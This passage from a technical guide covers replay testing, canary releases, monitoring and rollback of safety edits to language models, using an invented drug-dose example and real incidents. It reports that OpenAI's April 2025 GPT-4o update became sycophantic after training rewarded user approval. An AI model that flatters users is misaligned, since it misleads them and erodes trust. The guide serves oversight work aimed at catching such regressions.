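### What changes for a small edit

With a small edit, the developer can compare two replays instead of comparing a replay with real use, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol. If the replay conditions distort both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out. The developer can then forecast the edited model's real rate as

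$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} \times \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

where $r_{\text{old}}$ is the old model's real rate and $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the two rates in replay.

The harassment figures show how this can help. GPT-5.2's rate was 56.0 per 100,000 with real users but only 37.6 in replay, so replay missed about a third of the cases. GPT-5.4's rate in replay was 36.5. The formula gives a forecast of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer than the replay rate to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4.

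The correction would have improved four of the nine GPT-5.4 content-category forecasts, worsened three and hardly changed two. One reason for the mixed results is that some categories had only a handful of cases, so dividing by their replay rate adds noise. The correction should work better for a weight edit, because the original and edited models are nearly identical and replay is more likely to distort them equally. It would still fail if the edit made the model use a badly simulated tool more often.

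Rare situations are a bigger problem. According to OpenAI, its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a safety edit concerns an unusual kind of request, a random sample may contain hardly any relevant conversations. The developer has to search for them, replay more of them than chance would supply, and then correct for having done so. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of real conversations and the model fails in a share $r_h$ of that group, the overall failure rate is

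$$r = \sum_h W_h r_h$$

### Replaying the drug-dose edit

Suppose users ask for a child's dose in one of every 5,000 conversations and report that a child may have swallowed medicine in one of every 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 20 of the first kind and one of the second. The developer therefore uses a classifier to find more of both kinds in a much larger set of recorded conversations, then runs the original and edited models on the same openings. The results below are invented.

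| Conversations | Share of real use | Number replayed | Failures, old model | Failures, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a child's dose | 0.02% | 4,000 | 1,200 | 80 |
| Possible poisoning | 0.001% | 1,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Other medical questions | 2% | 20,000 | 100 | 160 |
| Everything else | 97.979% | 75,000 | 150 | 150 |

A reply fails in the first row if it states a dose, in the second if it gives no urgent advice, and in the others if it is unhelpful or harmful.

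Weighting each group by its share of real use gives about 2,120 failures per million conversations for the old model and 2,124 for the edited one. The totals are close because the edit's benefit and harm nearly cancel. Per million conversations, the edit prevents about 56 replies that state a child's dose and adds about 60 bad replies to other medical questions.

The poisoning results are more worrying. They hardly affect the total, but if the product handles 100 million conversations a month, failures in these emergencies would rise from about five to 15 a month. The developer should hold the release and have a doctor or pharmacist read all the failures in that group.

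Several details of the recordings need attention:

- The old model may already have stated a dose earlier in the conversation. The developer should group these cases separately, because the edited model may need to correct that dose as well as decline to give another.
- Removing personal information must not remove the child's age or weight, or the edited model will face a different question from the one the parent asked.
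- If users can send photos, the sample should include some conversations with photos of medicine labels. A sample like OpenAI's, which left out attached files, would miss them.
- The classifier will miss some relevant conversations, such as those with misspelt drug names. Reading a random sample of medical conversations that it did not flag would show how common this is.

A single new reply also can't show what happens when a parent objects to the refusal and asks again. The developer could have another language model play the parent for a few more messages, although real parents may react differently. Before any parents use the edited model, the developer should write down its forecast for each group so it can later check them against real conversations.

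## Canary release, monitoring and rollback

In a canary release, developers give a new version to a small share of users and compare it with the old version before releasing it more widely. At Microsoft, a system of this kind stopped nearly all suspicious cloud updates before they reached full production. A canary release is a much weaker test for rare or delayed harm from a language model, and its results can favour a harmful change that users like. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but withdrew the update days after release.

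### How a canary release works

In a canary release, a small part of a service gets the change and the rest is the control. The small part is called the canary, after the birds miners once took underground because dangerous gases affected them before people. Google gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, 1% of all requests fail while engineers find the problem. But a 1% error rate for the whole service can look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to monitor the two groups separately.

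A canary has to run long enough, and at busy enough times, to get a representative mix of requests. Chat models get more varied requests than most services, so their canaries need to handle more requests. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

The control group matters because users' behaviour changes over time. An engineer who compares a version released on Monday with the weekend's results may mistake the difference between weekday and weekend use for an effect of the release. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for an open-source release tool, recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version that starts at the same time and gets the same amount and type of traffic.

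A developer testing a chat model should assign each user to one version. If each message went to a random version, the old model might have to continue a conversation that the new one had started, and its replies would no longer show how the old model behaves on its own.

Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice. If the limits are too strict, frequent false alarms lead engineers to ignore the canary. The first stage should be small and test for obvious failures such as crashes, while later stages can include more users and subtler measures. Software can stop the release automatically when the canary's error rate is too far from the control's. In Spinnaker, engineers can also mark a measure as critical, so that a bad result on it fails the canary regardless of the others. For the drug-dose edit, emergency advice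 should be marked critical.

### Results from Microsoft

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives more detailed results from Microsoft, which uses a system of the same name to monitor updates to its cloud service, Azure. Engineers release each update in stages, and the system stops the release if the update appears to be causing faults.

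It is hard to work out which update caused a fault, because Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day and some hardware fails regardless of updates. Gandalf therefore checks whether faults match an update in time and place, and gives less weight to faults that were already occurring before the update.

During eight months of use in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software around customers' virtual machines. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, and no bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious updates before they reached production, and the rest early in production.

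Gandalf also assessed more than 1,200 regional updates to the services that manage Azure. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. Li and colleagues report its recall as 99.8%, but recall usually means the share of real problems caught, which here is 37 of 39, or about 95%. The higher figure matches the share of approved updates that had no real problem.

Gandalf's fast analysis covers the hour before and after an update and takes about five minutes. A slower analysis covers 30 days because some faults appear late. For example, operating systems crashed between 24 and 72 hours after one update to network software.

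In another case, Gandalf stopped an update at the canary stage, but the responsible team insisted the faults were unrelated and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, which gave the team a second chance to correct their mistake, and they found a real regression.

These results are strong evidence that staged release works for crashes and failed requests, which show up clearly in logs. When a model confidently gives a wrong drug dose, the logs record no error, so a developer needs people or another model to recognise the mistake.

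### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was a small file of threat-detection rules, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that such files did not go through the staged releases used for its main program. Employees got new versions of that program first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

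According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first few releases used a wildcard for the last input, so the program never had to read the missing value. One of the July rules did require it, which made the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automated checker had approved the file because it also expected 21 inputs.

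CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the affected program's installations were back online. Because the fault caused crashes quickly, a canary release to a small number of computers would almost certainly have revealed it. CrowdStrike has since added canary tests and now releases updates to one group of customers at a time, with a waiting period after each step.

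CrowdStrike released the faulty file partly because similar files had caused no trouble. A developer could easily treat a safety edit the same way, since it is also small, urgent and one of a series. But nine successful edits don't show that the tenth is safe, because all nine may have avoided an untested condition that the tenth triggers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update was a broad round of post-training rather than a narrow weight edit. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

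The model's results on OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update, mainly because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

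| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | It completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | It concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | It began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | It published a detailed account |

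The prompt change was a stopgap that quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure affected many people.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. Training had rewarded replies that users approved of, and the trial then judged the model largely by users' approval. With more users, OpenAI would have had more confidence in the same misleading result. OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on users' approval, such as how often the model endorsed a bad plan that a user seemed excited about.

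OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial results look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. Its first statement had proposed giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which may help, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a model that flatters them.

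The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its release, although Pearl (2026) notes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had reportedly become less lazy. Cancelling a release is the least disruptive form of rollback because no user has to change back.

### Later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

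A harmless fault at OpenAI shows how a behaviour can grow over several releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says did not look especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the word was especially common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI then tried another prompt fix. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding agent not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

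A canary compares a new version with the one before it, so a behavior that becomes slightly more common with each release may never cross the limit. A developer who makes frequent edits should also compare the latest model with a fixed older version.

In spring 2026, Anthropic had a more damaging series of faults in its coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights:

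| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Users found the model less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | A bug kept clearing it, so the model seemed forgetful |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | Coding quality fell, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

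The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to notice. This is a good reason to release one change at a time and record who received it and when.

The delay was costly. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic has since promised to use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable, and to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

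### How many turns a canary needs

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 behaviour at least once. One sighting doesn't show that the edit made the behaviour more common, however. To detect a rise from $p_1$ in the control group to $p_2$ in the canary group, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

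The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Under the formula, each group needs about 1.9 million turns to detect a doubling of the rate from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The developer would expect about 19 cases in the control group and 37 in the canary group.

| Rate before the edit | Turns to see it once | Turns per group to detect a 50% rise | Turns per group to detect a doubling |
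|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 62,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 620,000 | 190,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 62 million | 19 million |

If a product handles 10 million turns a day, a canary with 1% of traffic gets 100,000 a day. It would take three days to reach 300,000 turns and 19 days to reach 1.9 million. With 5% of traffic, reaching 1.9 million would take less than four days. The new version would handle the same total number of turns either way, but if it is badly broken, the larger canary does more damage before anyone can react, so it makes sense to start with 1% and expand after the first day or two.

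These numbers hold only if the developer can recognise every case without error. If an automated monitor wrongly flags one turn in 1,000, false alarms outnumber the additional real cases by about 100 to one, and detecting the rise from one to two in 100,000 would take about 125 million turns per group. Having people read the flagged turns solves most of this problem. Each group of 1.9 million turns would contain about 1,900 flagged turns, which would take roughly 65 hours to read at two minutes each.

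Turns from one user are also related, since someone who gets one bad reply may ask similar questions again. If each user contributes $m$ turns and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the developer needs to multiply the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the number of turns required almost doubles.

Each daily check of the results adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction works here too, using the number of planned checks. It suits problems that are common and not very dangerous. For a serious harm, the developer should pause the release and investigate after a single confirmed case, without waiting for statistical significance.

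### A canary for the drug-dose edit

In the replay example, the edit cut the failure rate on dose requests (one in 5,000 conversations) from 30% to 2%, but raised it on possible poisonings (one in 100,000) from 0.5% to 1.5%.

A canary would confirm the benefit quickly. About 30 dose requests per group would usually be enough, or about 150,000 conversations of all kinds. Detecting the harm would take about 1,240 poisoning conversations per group, or 124 million conversations of all kinds. Even if the product handled 100 million conversations a month and the developer gave the edited model to half of all users, the trial would take about two and a half months. By then, the edit would have caused more than ten extra failures in emergencies.

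A developer who relied on the canary would therefore see a clear success and miss the most serious regression. Developers have to use stored tests and replay to check how the edited model handles emergencies before release. The canary is better for finding problems that involve the live product, such as a new prompt that conflicts with the edit, or parents who rephrase a refused question until they get a dose.

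### Harm that users don't report

Users' ratings can also make a good edit look bad, the reverse of the GPT-4o case. A parent who wanted a dose and got a referral may click thumbs-down even though the edit worked as intended. A developer that requires satisfaction to stay level may therefore reject a good safety edit. The developer should track ratings on the target conversations but not let them block the release, and should have a pharmacist judge a sample of the replies.

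Some harm also comes late or happens outside the product. When a wrong dose makes a child ill, the developer may never hear about it. Dependence on a flattering model may take weeks to develop. A developer can keep a small control group on the old version for longer, but for a safety edit this leaves those users exposed to the original flaw.

Trial users bear the risk for everyone else, usually without knowing it. Asking for volunteers is fairer, but volunteers may be more experienced or more forgiving than ordinary users, and few may be parents with a sick child. Inviting selected organisations first can limit misuse, but their use can't show how the public will use a model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to give it to paying users within days.

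Developers cannot fully roll back a release of open weights. The developer can remove the file and publish a warning, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. A developer who plans to release edited weights openly should run the canary on its own servers first, although this will not show what happens when users train the model further or remove its system prompt.

### Rolling back an edit

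The fastest way to roll back is to keep the old version running beside the new one and send users back to it. Google calls this blue/green deployment and notes that it uses twice as many resources. A company serving a very large model may not be able to afford this for long, but it can keep the old weights ready to load.

Restoring the old weights also restores the original flaw. If the drug-dose edit fails in emergencies, rolling it back will make the model state children's doses with confidence again. The developer needs a stopgap, such as a written instruction, and should test that stopgap with the old weights before releasing the edit.

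Withdrawing an older edit is harder if others have followed it. Suppose the developer has made five edits and wants to undo the third. Subtracting its change does not recreate the model that would have existed without it, because the method calculated the fourth and fifth edits from weights that included the third. It is safer to start from the original weights, reapply the other four edits in one batch, and rerun the full test suite. This takes time, so the developer may first have to return users to the version before the third edit and use stopgaps for the flaws that the fourth and fifth edits fixed.

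A rollback can also upset people who had adapted to the new behaviour. According to tianpan.co (2026), the rollback is a second change for them, so a developer can get complaints from one group about the fault and from another about its removal. The risk of such complaints is a reason to withdraw a bad edit early and announce the withdrawal, but a weak reason to leave a dangerous edit in place.

### What the record of an edit must contain

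Gandalf can link a fault to an update because Azure records the time, location and version of each update, and keeps matching details for each fault. A developer needs similar records for a model, along with everything required to rebuild the old version:

| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of the weights before and after, and the location of the old file | To confirm that the restored model is exactly the one users had before |
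| The system prompt, filters, settings, tools and serving software | Old weights with a new prompt may be a combination that nobody has tested |
| The editing method, training examples, settings and matrices changed | To rebuild the model with or without the edit |
| The edit's purpose and the decisions on borderline cases, such as the nurse's request | To tell side effects from intended changes |
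| The order of all edits | To find later edits that depend on this one |
| The version of each test, the results, the limits set in advance and any testers' objections | To see what the developer knew when it approved the edit |
| The time and size of each release stage, and which users were in it | To match complaints to changes |
| The stop rules and the people who can order a rollback | To avoid delay at night or on a weekend |
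| A tested stopgap for the original flaw | To protect users once the old weights are back |
| Customers who have their own copies | To tell them to replace the model |

The tests change too, so they need their own version history. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated list of corrections. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, it noted the change and added the model's results on the new versions.

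Before any users get the edit, the developer should also rehearse the rollback by restoring the old version from the record and checking that its fingerprints and test results match. CrowdStrike included rollback testing among the improvements it promised after its outage.
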